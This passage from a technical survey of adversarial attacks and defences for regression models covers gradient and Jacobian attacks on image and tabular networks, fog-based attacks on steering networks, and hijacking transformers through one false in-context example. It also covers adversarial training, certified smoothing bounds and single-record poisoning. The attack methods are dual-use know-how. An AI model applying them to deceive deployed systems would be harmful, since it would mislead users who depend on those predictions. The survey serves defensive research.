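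Under an ℓ1 budget, the attack changes only the input whose column in $J$ is longest. For a greyscale image, this is a one-pixel attack. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the exact worst case is impractical to compute, so Balda and colleagues choose the sign of each input's change greedily. They start with the input that has the longest column, then give each further input the sign that makes its column agree best with the running total of signed columns.

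A network that reproduces colour photographs of 680 by 480 pixels has nearly a million inputs and as many outputs, so its Jacobian has nearly a trillion entries. In such cases, Balda and colleagues instead use the gradient of the squared error with a random start, which doesn't require storing the Jacobian.

The attacks were tested on three image networks, with results averaged over 20 images from each dataset. Two were autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it. The autoencoder for handwritten digits removed random noise but not adversarial noise. The one for small colour photographs withstood changes to a single pixel, but adversarial changes to 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image, did much more damage than random changes to the same number. The third network, which adds colour to greyscale photographs, was far more fragile. Repeating the linear approximation reduced its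 output quality by more than 10 decibels, equivalent to at least a tenfold rise in MSE, although the original and altered photographs looked nearly identical. These results suggest that autoencoders are comparatively robust, but 20 images per dataset and one network design per task are too few to establish it.

### The same attack on tables

Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, adapted the Jacobian method to tabular data. They limit the change $e$ by

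$$\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}e\rVert_p \le \delta$$

where $\Sigma$ is typically the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\delta$ is now the size of the budget. If $\Sigma$ is diagonal, this simply measures each change in standard deviations. The attack finds the direction that moves the outputs furthest, then tries both signs and keeps the one that leaves the prediction further from the truth.

The table shows the mean absolute error on four datasets under ℓ2 attacks. The figures for random noise are the worst results from three kinds of noise with the same budget.

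| Prediction | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-plant output | 0.2 | 0.0064 | 0.0069 | 0.0142 |
| Wine quality (0 to 10) | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Age of abalone | 0.1 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2.40 |
| Flight arrival time | 0.2 | 0.0092 | 0.0107 | 0.0325 |

The flight network is the most important case because it comes from air-traffic control and was trained on over two million records. The attack more than tripled its error, while random noise of the same size increased it by about 16%. An ℓ∞ attack with the same nominal budget, which can change every input by the full amount, raised the error to 0.0525.

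One of Gupta and colleagues' checks indicates that these figures understate the worst case. When they attacked only 8 of the 11 wine features, the average shift in the prediction rose slightly, from 0.12 to 0.13. Restricting the attacker can't increase the true worst-case shift, so the attack on all 11 features must have missed changes that would have shifted the prediction more. The likely cause is the linear approximation, although they found that refining the ℓ2 attack with further gradient steps brought only a marginal improvement.

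*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports a much larger failure. On the Wine dataset, an undefended network's root mean squared error rose from 0.75 to over 15 under attack. If the responses are quality scores from 0 to 10, an error of 15 puts predictions well outside the possible range, and a simple check on the output would expose the attack. The smaller error in Gupta and colleagues' test could be harder to notice, since a score of 6.6 instead of 6 looks ordinary.

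### Do generative models resist better?

A regression has no class label to flip, so researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack. The astronomer David Hogg proposed three criteria in *my definition of an adversarial attack* (2019). The change to the input must be small. It must be irrelevant, meaning perpendicular to the direction in which the output should respond, based on scientific knowledge. And it must move the prediction much more than an equally large change in that expected direction would. These criteria address the problem that changing an input can also change the correct output, but only in fields where researchers know the expected direction independently of the model.

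*Adversarial Attacks Against Linear and Deep-Learning Regressions in Astronomy* came from a student project by Huang, Martin and colleagues, with Hogg as a mentor. It uses 1,000 spectra from the APOGEE sky survey to compare three models that estimate the properties of stars from their spectra. The first is a linear regression. The second, AstroNN, is a Bayesian neural network, which gives a distribution of predictions instead of a single number. The third, The Cannon, is a quadratic generative model. It predicts a spectrum from a star's properties and searches for the properties that best fit the observed spectrum.

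Huang and colleagues attacked each model with one FGSM step and divided the resulting error by the error from random changes of the same size. At a step size of 0.01, this "sensitivity quotient" was 6.92 for linear regression, 6.93 for AstroNN and 4.50 for The Cannon. They suggest that generative models such as The Cannon are more robust because they follow the causal direction, from a star's properties to its light.

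Fitting a spectrum with a generative model, which predicts spectra from a star's properties, is plausibly more robust to attack than mapping spectra directly to properties. If an attacker alters a spectrum in a way that no change in the star's properties could produce, the best-fitting star stays roughly the same, because no other star explains the alteration better. A direct model can give weight to such meaningless patterns. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024) finds a related difference for ordinary measurement noise. Noisy inputs systematically bias direct models, whereas a generative model avoids that bias by treating the noisy spectrum as an output. The paper doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

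The experiment is weak evidence for the idea. It has only one generative model, which also differs from the other two in form and fitting procedure, so the causal direction may not be what matters. The quotient is also a doubtful measure of robustness. Multiplying all of a linear model's coefficients by 10 makes both the attack and the random noise 10 times as damaging, and the quotient doesn't change. A model can therefore have a low quotient because random noise disturbs it badly too. Huang and colleagues add that their results mostly fit the intuition that more complex models are more vulnerable, but a difference between 6.92 and 6.93 doesn't support that.

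A single gradient step may also have been less effective against The Cannon than against the other models, since The Cannon's predictions come from a search. The team tried no other kind of attack, described the ones they found as "not incredibly successful", and said they didn't consider the question settled. Hogg had conjectured in *What's an adversarial attack against a regression?* (2019) that standard astronomical regressions would be vulnerable to changes in a single pixel, but the team left testing this for later work.

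### Which altered records could exist

Gradient attacks treat features as if each could be changed independently. Nguyen and Raff let their attacker alter any feature, although most entries in their malware data are zeros. If those features are counts of a program's actions, lowering a zero gives a negative count, which no program could produce. In the flight data, the inputs include both the distance and the coordinates of the two airports, so changing the distance alone describes an impossible route. Scaling by a full covariance matrix favors changes that follow the usual correlations, but doesn't rule out the others.

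Gupta and colleagues excluded categorical inputs such as the airline, partly because a switched category is easy to detect. This restriction barely weakened the attack. The average shift in the predicted age of abalone was 0.36 with or without it, and the shift in predicted flight times also stayed the same.

Rules that link features can matter much more. Suppose a model predicts an interest rate with slopes of 2 on mortgage debt, 2 on card debt and −3 on total debt, and an attacker who wants to raise the rate may change each feature by up to 0.1. Without a rule linking the features, the attacker raises the first two and lowers the third, which raises the rate by 0.7. But total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt. Correcting the total after the attack puts it 0.2 above its original value, which exceeds the 0.1 limit and lowers the rate by 0.2 overall. The best attack that obeys both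 the rule and the limit raises the rate by only 0.1.

The attacker therefore has to take the rules into account while searching. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto et al., 2025) uses a version of PGD that subtracts a penalty for each broken rule from the attacker's objective, so the gradient discourages impossible combinations, and repairs the record after every step. If this fails, a slower genetic search looks for records that fool the model, stay close to the original and satisfy the rules. The paper's credit dataset has 28 features and 9 non-linear rules, and its hospital dataset has 186 features and 31 linear rules. The attacks target class labels, but the same method would work for regression with the predicted number as the objective.

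An attacker may be unable to produce a record even if it obeys every rule. A homeowner can misreport the number of rooms but can't easily change the district's crime rate, and altering the air temperature in a power plant's records would require access to its sensors or database.

With images, an attacker may be able to make large changes that still look natural. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, attacked two networks that predict a car's steering angle from a camera image. They trained an image generator to turn sunny scenes into foggy ones, and added a term to its training objective that rewards a large change in the predicted angle:

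$$L = \theta - \lVert N(\phi(x)) - N(x)\rVert$$

Here $N$ is the steering network, $\phi(x)$ is the foggy version of scene $x$, and $\theta$ is the minimum target deviation, set at 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). The fog changed the predicted angle by an average of 1.81 radians for one network and 1.88 for the other, both over 100 degrees. Retraining the networks on fog from the same generator reduced these averages to 0.17 and 0.20 radians.

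As the formula stands, $\theta$ is a constant, so it can't affect the gradients or enforce a minimum. Machiraju and Balasubramanian report that setting it to zero spoiled the images, but that must have had some other cause, such as chance or a detail of the software. They also assume that a human driver would steer the same way with the fog as without it. But if the fog hides a bend in the road, the image may no longer show which way to steer. Their ten volunteers judged only how realistic the images looked, and on average somewhat under half found the fog realistic enough.

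### Models that learn from examples at prediction time

The networks in these older experiments learned one task from one dataset, and their weights stayed fixed during the attack. Some newer models use a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which can predict the response for a new case from solved examples supplied as context, without changing its weights. An attacker at prediction time can then alter the new case, the examples, or both. Altering an example resembles poisoning, but it damages the prediction immediately, without the model being refitted.

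Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, studied transformers trained to solve linear regression problems in this way, with 20 features and 40 examples per training problem. They prove that in a simplified transformer with one layer, an attacker who replaces a single example can force any prediction. Earlier research had shown that this kind of model performs one step of gradient descent on its examples. With $M$ examples, a new case $x_q$ and a step size $\eta$, the prediction is roughly

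$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\,x_i^\top x_q$$

Each example simply adds its own term. If the other examples contribute $s$ and the attacker wants the prediction $y_{\text{bad}}$, the false example needs the response

$$y_{\text{adv}} = \frac{M\,(y_{\text{bad}} - s)}{\eta\;x_{\text{adv}}^\top x_q}$$

Suppose $M = 40$, $\eta = 1$ and $s = 2$, and the attacker wants a prediction of 10. With ordinary features for which $x_{\text{adv}}^\top x_q = 4$, the false response must be 80, an obvious outlier because responses in these problems have a standard deviation of about 4.5. The attacker could instead keep the response at 4 and use features about four times their usual size, pointing in the same direction as the new case. Under the theorem, the attacker can make either the features or the response look normal, but not necessarily both. An attacker who can replace ten examples can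 hide more easily, since each then needs a response of only about 8.

Anwar and colleagues also hijacked larger transformers, built like the language model GPT-2, which are too complicated for the proof. They used gradients to find the false examples. These attacks transferred well between small transformers, but poorly between larger ones that differed only in their random starting weights, and poorly between transformers and ordinary least squares. An attacker who practises on a substitute model may therefore fail against the real one, but poor transfer offers no protection if the attacker has the real model's weights.

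Tabular foundation models apply the same principle to real tables. TabPFN and TabICL are transformers trained on huge numbers of synthetic datasets, and they make predictions for a new table by taking its labelled rows as context. Djilani and colleagues altered only the new cases, not the context, with an attack budget of 0.5. On the credit data, TabPFN's second version recognized 8.5% of the cases in the class under attack and TabICL 10.2%, compared with 52.6% for the most robust specialized network. Attackers can also use a foundation model as a substitute model after supplying it with a modest sample of data. Records altered to fool the substitute often fool conventional tree-based models as well.

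*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports more favourable results. It compares TabPFN with XGBoost, a widely used tree-based method, on 49 datasets under eight kinds of data alteration. TabPFN had the higher average score under all eight, though one of the differences could be due to chance. It also led on clean data, by 0.854 to 0.828. That lead grew to 0.046 under one poisoning attack but shrank under some other alterations. The two studies use different attacks and comparison models, so both results can hold. But both test classification, and neither measures how far an attacker can move a foundation model's numeric predictions.

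Research on forecasting is closer to regression. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) attacks six pretrained forecasters, including Google's TimesFM, Amazon's Chronos and a version of TabPFN adapted to time series. The white-box attack takes 300 PGD steps. The black-box attack cannot access gradients, so it estimates them by changing the input slightly and comparing the forecasts, using at most 500 queries. The study also varies which part of the series the attacker can alter. In practice, someone who compromises a sensor can falsify its new readings but not the ones already stored elsewhere.

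## Training regressors to withstand altered inputs

An analyst who expects altered inputs can prepare for them while fitting the model. The best-known method is adversarial training, which fits the model to the worst permitted version of each training record. For linear regression, the analyst solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\big(y_i-w^\top(x_i+\delta_i)-b\big)^2$$

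The inner maximum is an imaginary attacker's best change to each record, and the outer minimum is the analyst's choice of coefficients. Problems of this kind are usually expensive, because every trial set of coefficients requires a new attack on every record. For a linear model, however, the inner maximum is just the worst-case squared error given earlier, so the attacker drops out:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_q\big)^2$$

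Here $r_i$ is the residual of record $i$. Each term is the square of a convex function that is never negative, so the sum is convex too. Standard software can therefore find the best coefficients without simulating any attacks.

### How the penalty shrinks a coefficient

The surveyor's four sales lie exactly on the line 520 − 20 × km. Suppose sellers may misstate the distance by up to $\varepsilon$. The table gives the coefficient that adversarial training produces for each value of $\varepsilon$. The errors are root mean squared errors, in thousands of pounds.

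| Budget (km) | Coefficient | Error on honest inputs | Worst-case error | Worst-case error of least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −20 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.0 | −20 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1.1 | −11.5 | 9.5 | 21.6 | 22.0 |
| 1.2 | −3.4 | 18.5 | 22.3 | 24.0 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 25.0 |

Up to a budget of 1 km, adversarial training returns the ordinary least-squares line. Beyond that the coefficient falls quickly, and at 1.25 km the model values every house at £470,000. Expanding the square explains the sudden change:

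$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2\;+\;2\,\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_q\,\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|\;+\;\varepsilon^2\lVert w\rVert_q^2$$

Shrinking the coefficient by a small amount $h$ lowers the last term by $40\varepsilon^2h$. It also makes the line's prediction for each sale wrong by $h$ times the sale's distance from the centre of the data. That distance averages 1 km, so the middle term rises by $40\varepsilon h$. The decrease exceeds the increase only when $\varepsilon$ is above 1. LASSO and ridge regression have no such threshold on these data, so even a weak penalty shrinks the coefficient. LASSO with $\lambda = 10$, for example, gives −16.

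The defence helps too little here to justify the loss of accuracy. At 1.1 km, the surveyor accepts a typical error of £9,500 on unaltered inputs to cut the worst case from £22,000 to £21,600. Distance is the model's only feature, so adversarial training can only reduce its weight. With several features, training can also redistribute the weight, for instance by spreading it over duplicate thermometers to resist an ℓ2 attack.

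### Links to LASSO and ridge regression

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the norm in the expanded formula is the ℓ1 norm. The middle term is then a LASSO penalty whose strength, $2\varepsilon$ times the average absolute residual, changes with the fit. Under an ℓ2 budget, the last term is a ridge penalty, and the middle term penalizes the unsquared length of the coefficient vector.

In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) compared adversarial training with LASSO and ridge regression on data from 442 diabetes patients, using ten variables such as age and blood pressure. As the perturbation budget grew, ℓ∞ adversarial training dropped variables in nearly the same pattern as LASSO. The ℓ2 version resembled ridge regression until the budget reached about 0.3, when all its coefficients became zero, whereas ridge coefficients only approach zero.

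*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that the match with LASSO can be exact, but only under restrictive conditions. The features must average zero, the responses must be positive, the model must have no constant term, and the coefficients must be small enough that no prediction exceeds the true response. The average absolute residual then equals the average response whatever the coefficients are, so the strength of the penalty is fixed, as in LASSO.

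Square-root LASSO is a closer relative. It takes the square root of the squared error before adding the ℓ1 penalty:

$$\min_{w}\;\lVert y-Xw\rVert_2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Square-root LASSO is the exact defence against a slightly different attacker. In adversarial training, the attacker can change each record by a limited amount, while in square-root LASSO the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the changes to each feature across all the records. With a limit of 2 km on the distance column, an attacker could change the recorded distance for four houses by 1 km each or for a single house by 2 km.

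Both methods solve a practical problem with LASSO. The right LASSO penalty, $\lambda$, depends on how noisy the responses are, which the analyst rarely knows. If the noise doubles, $\lambda$ has to double. In adversarial training, larger noise produces larger residuals, which automatically strengthen the penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound for ℓ∞ training with a budget proportional to $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$, for $m$ features and $n$ records. This budget doesn't depend on the noise level, but it is chosen for accuracy on unaltered data and may not match what a real attacker can do.

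### Budgets that are too small or too large

The threshold in the house-price example also appears in models with more features than records. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training then returns the exact fit with the smallest dual norm whenever the budget is at or below

$$\bar\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n\,\max_i|\hat\alpha_i|}$$

Here $\hat\alpha_i$ measures how fast the norm of the coefficients must grow as response $i$ changes. The analyst could reduce the norm by no longer fitting one record exactly. Below the threshold, the extra error on that record raises the objective more than the smaller norm lowers it, even for the record where the reduction from the smaller norm is greatest.

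An analyst who trains with an ℓ2 budget no larger than a threshold $\bar\varepsilon$ gets the ordinary minimum-norm solution, which Hao and Zhang found can be extremely fragile when the responses are noisy. But this also means that the minimum-norm solution already has whatever protection comes from training with a budget of $\bar\varepsilon$. In Ribeiro and colleagues' simulations with 60 records, $\bar\varepsilon$ rose with the number of features.

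At the other extreme, all the coefficients are zero once the budget reaches $\lVert X^\top y\rVert_p/\lVert y\rVert_1$. For the four house sales, measured from their averages, this threshold is the 1.25 km in the table. The analyst has to choose a budget between the two limits, and matching the expected attack isn't always best. In some of the simulations, a model trained with a different budget from the attacker's did better under attack.

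If an attacker exceeds the training budget, a linear model's protection weakens gradually, because the largest shift in its prediction is still the attacker's actual budget times the dual norm of the coefficients. If a seller lied about the distance by 2 km, the prediction of the model trained for 1.1 km would shift by £23,000, compared with £40,000 for the least-squares line. Preparing for the wrong norm can be worse than underestimating the budget, as the minimum-norm solution's weakness against ℓ∞ attacks showed.

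### The price in ordinary accuracy

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculated how much ordinary accuracy a robust model must give up. They assume independent, normally distributed features with equal variance, a truly linear relationship with normal noise, and an attacker with an ℓ2 budget. If $w_0$ contains the true coefficients and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, the ordinary error $S$ and worst-case error $A$ of a model with coefficients $\hat w$ are

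$$S=\sigma^2+\lVert\hat w-w_0\rVert_2^2,\qquad A=S+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\lVert\hat w\rVert_2\sqrt S+\varepsilon^2\lVert\hat w\rVert_2^2$$

The factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.8, is the average absolute value of a standard normal residual. The true coefficients minimize $S$, but longer coefficient vectors let an attacker change the prediction more. Javanmard and colleagues prove that the best compromises all scale down the true coefficients without changing their direction. The table applies the formulas to a noise variance of 1, true coefficients of length 1 and a budget of 0.5.

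| Share of true coefficients kept | Ordinary squared error | Worst-case squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 75% | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 52% | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Keeping 52% of the coefficients minimizes worst-case error but raises ordinary error by 23%. Keeping 75% achieves almost four-fifths of the reduction in worst-case error and raises ordinary error by only 6%. In this setting, an analyst should probably choose a model well below maximum robustness unless attacks are very common.

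These figures are the best achievable with unlimited data. Javanmard and colleagues also analyse adversarial training on finite data, where the number of records and the number of features grow in a fixed ratio. They hold the attacker's budget fixed and vary the budget used in training. As the number of records per feature rises, the results approach the best possible trade-off.

When a dataset has fewer records than features, adversarial training may involve no trade-off at first. A moderate training budget also lowers the ordinary error, because it keeps the model from fitting noise. This benefit shrinks as data accumulate. With ten records per feature, the ordinary error barely changes at small training budgets and then climbs. An analyst with little data therefore has more reason to try adversarial training, even if attacks seem unlikely. But ridge regression might reduce the ordinary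 error just as well, so a fair test should include it.

### Penalizing unstable neural networks

For a neural network, the inner maximum has no simple formula. One shortcut is to penalize the gradient of the squared error with respect to the input. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the penalty for one record is

$$\varepsilon\,\big\lVert\nabla_x(f(x)-y)^2\big\rVert_1 = 2\,\varepsilon\,|f(x)-y|\;\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1$$

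This is the middle term of the expanded formula, with the gradient in place of the coefficients. It is zero when the network fits a record exactly, however large the gradient is at that point.

Nguyen and Raff object that gradient penalties also discourage legitimate changes in the output, since a regression model should respond to its inputs. Their alternative penalizes only changes that look too large. For each training record $x_i$, they find its nearest neighbour $x_i'$ in the training data, with response $y_i'$. They then draw random changes $\Delta$ and calculate

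$$\Omega_i=\mathbb E_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\le\,\beta\lVert x_i-x_i'\rVert}\Big[\big(f(x_i+\Delta)-f(x_i)\big)^2\;\mathbf 1\big\{|f(x_i+\Delta)-f(x_i)|>|y_i-y_i'|\big\}\Big]$$

The neighbour determines both the size of the region, scaled by $\beta$, and the tolerance. If the most similar house sold for £10,000 less, the penalty applies only when the prediction changes by more than £10,000 within the region. The analyst adds $\lambda\Omega_i$ to the squared error and estimates the average from 100 random changes.

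Training with random changes can also weaken a deliberate attack, even though random changes badly understate the worst case. If the network is roughly linear near an input, the average squared effect of random changes is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, so a penalty that reduces one also reduces the other. The penalty's tolerance weakens this argument, because the effect of random changes may stay below the tolerance while an attacker who aligns the changes exceeds it. The tolerance also depends on noisy responses. If a house's nearest neighbour sold to a business partner at an inflated price, the penalty will permit very large changes in the predicted price around that house.

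The table gives the average MSE of Nguyen and Raff's networks with and without the ten-step attack described earlier.

| Target | Undefended: no attack | Undefended: attack | Stability penalty: no attack | Stability penalty: attack | Gradient penalty: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 14.7 | 48.9 | 14.8 | 25.0 | 37.3 |
| Murders per community | 1,840 | 2,010 | 252 | 287 | 1,910 |
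| Position of a CT scan slice | 94.1 | 522 | 145 | 321 | 376 |
| Malware risk score | 0.067 | 0.322 | 0.062 | 0.251 | 0.157 |
| Ship's compressor decay | 0.00034 | 0.0173 | 0.00031 | 0.0118 | 0.0142 |
| Ship's turbine decay | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.00016 | 0.0127 | 0.0133 |

The stability penalty had the lowest error under attack on five of the six targets. The Boston result is the most convincing, because the error under attack halved with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. On the murder data, the penalty mostly corrected a network that was already inaccurate before the attack. The improvement on turbine decay is far smaller than the variation between training runs. On compressor decay, the typical error under attack fell only from 0.13 to 0.11, so the predictions remained useless.

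The gradient penalty's win on the malware data is suspicious. It needed a strength of 2.9, 29 times the theoretical value for the budget of 0.1. The ten-step attack also did slightly less damage than the single-step attack (0.157 against 0.169), although extra steps should normally help the attacker. The difference could be chance, but it would also occur if the heavy penalty had flattened the network's output, leaving the attack with uninformative gradients.

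Nguyen and Raff assume that the defender knows the attack budget. The stability formula doesn't contain the budget, but they chose $\lambda$ and $\beta$ to minimize the error under attacks of exactly 0.1. They didn't test larger attacks, and the penalty doesn't limit the network's behaviour outside the regions it samples.

### Training against an uncertain attacker

An analyst who doesn't know how an attacker will behave can train against a range of attacks. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* represents the attacker by a probability distribution over altered inputs. One defence trains the network on inputs drawn from this distribution. Another, applied after an input arrives, averages the network's predictions for the stored training records, weighting each record by how likely the attacker would be to turn it into the received input.

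The experiments use an ℓ2 budget of 2 and two datasets, one on wine quality and one on the energy efficiency of buildings. The table gives root mean squared errors, including the highest error across four kinds of attack.

| Defence | Wine: no attack | Wine: worst attack | Energy: no attack | Energy: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 22.5 | 2.32 | 9.73 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.76 | 8.60 | 2.41 | 8.59 |
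| Mixture of attack types | 0.74 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 4.69 |
| Attacks from a second network | 0.79 | 0.96 | 2.25 | 5.91 |
| Working backwards, with updating | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.96 | 3.19 |

One attack raised the undefended model's error on Wine above 22, compared with the error of over 15 mentioned earlier. The best-defended Wine model was trained on an equal mix of unaltered inputs and attacks generated by a second neural network, and its error rose only from 0.79 to 0.96.

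Wine scores vary little, so a low error here is weak evidence of protection. In the public dataset, their standard deviation is between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the colour of the wine. If the errors are in the original quality points, always predicting the average score would do at least as well as the defended model, whose error is 0.96. The defence prevents absurd predictions, which a simple range check could also catch, but it doesn't keep the model useful under attack.

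The Energy results are more encouraging. Working backwards kept the error at about 3.2 under every attack, on responses with a standard deviation of roughly 10, though it started from a higher error on unaltered inputs. It also requires the training data for every prediction and a formula for how likely each alteration is, and no such formula exists for many realistic attacks.

Standard adversarial training did poorly, but a stronger version might have done better, since the one tested was trained on single-step attacks and then evaluated against attacks with up to 50 steps. The regression tests also used only one attack budget, so they can't show how quickly each defence fails when an attacker exceeds that budget or uses a method to which the assumed distribution gives little weight.

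### Attackers who react to the deployed model

The two-level problem described earlier had the attacker choosing data first and the analyst fitting a model to it. Benfield and colleagues reverse the order for attacks at prediction time. The analyst publishes a linear model, and sellers then adjust their records to get the valuation they want. The analyst's problem is

$$\min_w\;\max_{X\in S(w)}\;F(w,X)$$

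$S(w)$ contains the altered records that bring the predictions closest to the sellers' target values, subject to the minimum cosine similarity described earlier. $F$ adds the average squared error on ordinary training records to the average squared error on the altered ones, using their true responses. The attacker here wants a specific valuation, such as one £40,000 too high, whereas adversarial training assumes an attacker who wants the largest possible error.

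Several altered records may serve a seller equally well. Benfield and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that the seller picks the one that hurts the analyst most, and they present this as an advantage over earlier models. The assumption should make no difference with a linear model, because the analyst's loss depends on an altered record only through the model's prediction for it, and all of a seller's best options give the same prediction.

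A bigger difficulty is that the cosine limit does not restrict a record's scale, so a seller can often reach the target exactly by scaling the whole record. The squared error on that record is then the squared difference between the target and the true price, whatever coefficients the analyst chooses, so training on it does not help the model resist.

The experiments used 4,898 wines and 414 house sales. Benfield and colleagues altered a tenth of the test records, aiming to push predictions to two standard deviations above the true values. Their model's error was high when the imaginary attacker could alter one training record and lowest with two. With more, it rose gradually to about the level of ordinary linear regression. This makes the defence hard to rely on, particularly if an analyst has to choose the number of alterable records without seeing the attacks. Benfield and colleagues compared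 their model only with ordinary regression, so it isn't clear whether the game improves on the simpler formula for adversarial training.

They also use the solution to identify vulnerable features. In the housing data, the attacker changed the distance to the nearest station most and the longitude and transaction date least. They conclude that distance is the most resilient feature, because it needed a large change to affect the valuation. But an attacker with a limited budget concentrates on features with large coefficients. A feature the attacker hardly changes may have too little influence to be worth altering, so the surveyor should probably check the distance first.

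### Certified bounds

A defence that withstands the attacks in an experiment may still fail against a better attack. A certified bound guarantees that no change to the input within a stated budget $\varepsilon$ can move the prediction by more than a tolerance $\tau$. Linear models have an exact bound, since the largest possible shift in the prediction is $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_q$. In 2018, Nguyen and Raff saw no obvious way to extend the provable defences for neural-network classifiers to regression, because those defences require the output to stay the same.

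Recent work mostly uses randomized smoothing, which replaces a network $f$ with its average prediction over many noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x)=\mathbb E\big[f(x+e)\big],\qquad e\sim\mathcal N(0,s^2I)$$

The averaging in randomized smoothing flattens sharp local changes in the network's output. It also requires no retraining, an advantage that *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) emphasizes. *FS-IQA* (2025) uses smoothing to certify lower and upper bounds on predicted image-quality scores. The paper describes certification as fundamentally harder for regression than for classification, and notes that earlier bounds assume the model's outputs fall within a known range.

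Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, derive bounds that don't need that assumption. They first measure $C$, the variance of the network's predictions over the noisy copies. An attack moves the centre of the noise, which makes some of the copies more likely and others less. The average prediction can change only if the network's outputs differ across those copies, so a small variance limits the damage. The smoothed prediction is certain to stay within $\tau$ for any change with an ℓ2 norm below

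$$R=s\sqrt{\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\tau^2}{C}\right)}$$

The variance doesn't show whether the outputs follow a steady slope or fluctuate irregularly. Zhang and Frank therefore add the length $G$ of the smoothed model's gradient, and prove that a change of size $R$ shifts the prediction by at most

$$R\,G+\sqrt{C-s^2G^2}\;\sqrt{e^{R^2/s^2}-1-R^2/s^2}$$

The first term is the effect of the slope. The second covers the variation that the slope doesn't explain, and it grows very quickly once $R$ exceeds the noise level $s$.

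For the surveyor's linear model, including the gradient gives the exact limit on safe changes, because the slope explains all the variation and the second term disappears. With noise of 1 km, the valuations have a standard deviation of £20,000. For a tolerance of £20,000, the variance alone certifies changes of up to 0.83 km, while the true limit is 1 km. For a tolerance of £40,000, it certifies up to 1.27 km, while the true limit is 2 km. Smoothing doesn't make this model any safer, because averaging a straight line returns the same line.

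Earlier methods for regression, such as α-smoothing, estimate how often the noisy predictions fall inside an acceptable range. Zhang and Frank argue that this discards information about how far the predictions move. They also point out that those guarantees are centred on the original network's output, although the analyst uses the smoothed output. On the task of predicting how far a handwritten digit has been rotated, they report significantly tighter bounds than α-smoothing when they include the gradient.

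The certificate is centred on the smoothed prediction, so the analyst can use it even when they see only the altered input. If the unaltered input lies within $R$ of the received one, the two predictions differ by at most $\tau$. In practice, the analyst has to estimate $C$ and $G$ from random samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. The certificate also does not measure accuracy, since a model that gives every house the same price would pass for any budget.

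The guarantee doesn't cover changes larger than the certified radius, though the prediction may still be acceptable. The radius is also measured in the ℓ2 norm, which has the drawbacks for tabular data described earlier. Adding Gaussian noise to a category such as employment status produces a record with no clear meaning.

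## Changing a chosen regression coefficient with one data point

Adversarial training and certified bounds protect a model against altered inputs, but they rely on the training records being genuine. Poisoning attacks exploit this. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues observe that most poisoning attacks on regression aim to raise the overall error, but an attacker who only wants to distort the model's explanation can target a single coefficient.

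### The effect of one added record

Let $X$ be the table of genuine features, with one row per record, and $y$ the column of responses. Least squares gives the coefficients $\beta_0 = AX^\top y$, where $A=(X^\top X)^{-1}$. A false record with features $x_0$ and response $y_0$ adds $x_0x_0^\top$ to $X^\top X$ and $x_0y_0$ to $X^\top y$. A standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives the new inverse, and the coefficients become

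$$\hat\beta=\beta_0+\frac{A\,x_0\,\big(y_0-x_0^\top\beta_0\big)}{1+x_0^\top A\,x_0}$$

The bracket is the record's residual, measured from the model fitted to the genuine data. The pull on the coefficients is proportional to this residual, so a false record that lies exactly on the old line changes nothing, however extreme it is. The vector $Ax_0$ determines how the coefficients share the change. The quantity $x_0^\top Ax_0$ grows as the features move away from those of the other records, and it gives the record's leverage once it has joined the data:

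$$h=\frac{x_0^\top A\,x_0}{1+x_0^\top A\,x_0}$$

Leverage is between 0 and 1. If the model has a constant, $x_0$ includes an extra entry of 1. The surveyor's false sale at 5 km had a residual of £100,000 and a leverage of 0.6. The formula gives the same change in the slope as refitting did, from −20 to 0.

A model with one feature and no constant shows the effect of moving the added record further out. Suppose the squares of the genuine feature values add up to 10 and the original coefficient is 1. The formula for the new coefficient then simplifies to $(10+x_0y_0)/(10+x_0^2)$.

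| False record | Residual before refitting | Leverage | New coefficient | Residual after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | −2 | 0.09 | 0.82 | −1.82 |
| (3, −3) | −6 | 0.47 | 0.05 | −3.16 |
| (4, −4) | −8 | 0.62 | −0.23 | −3.08 |
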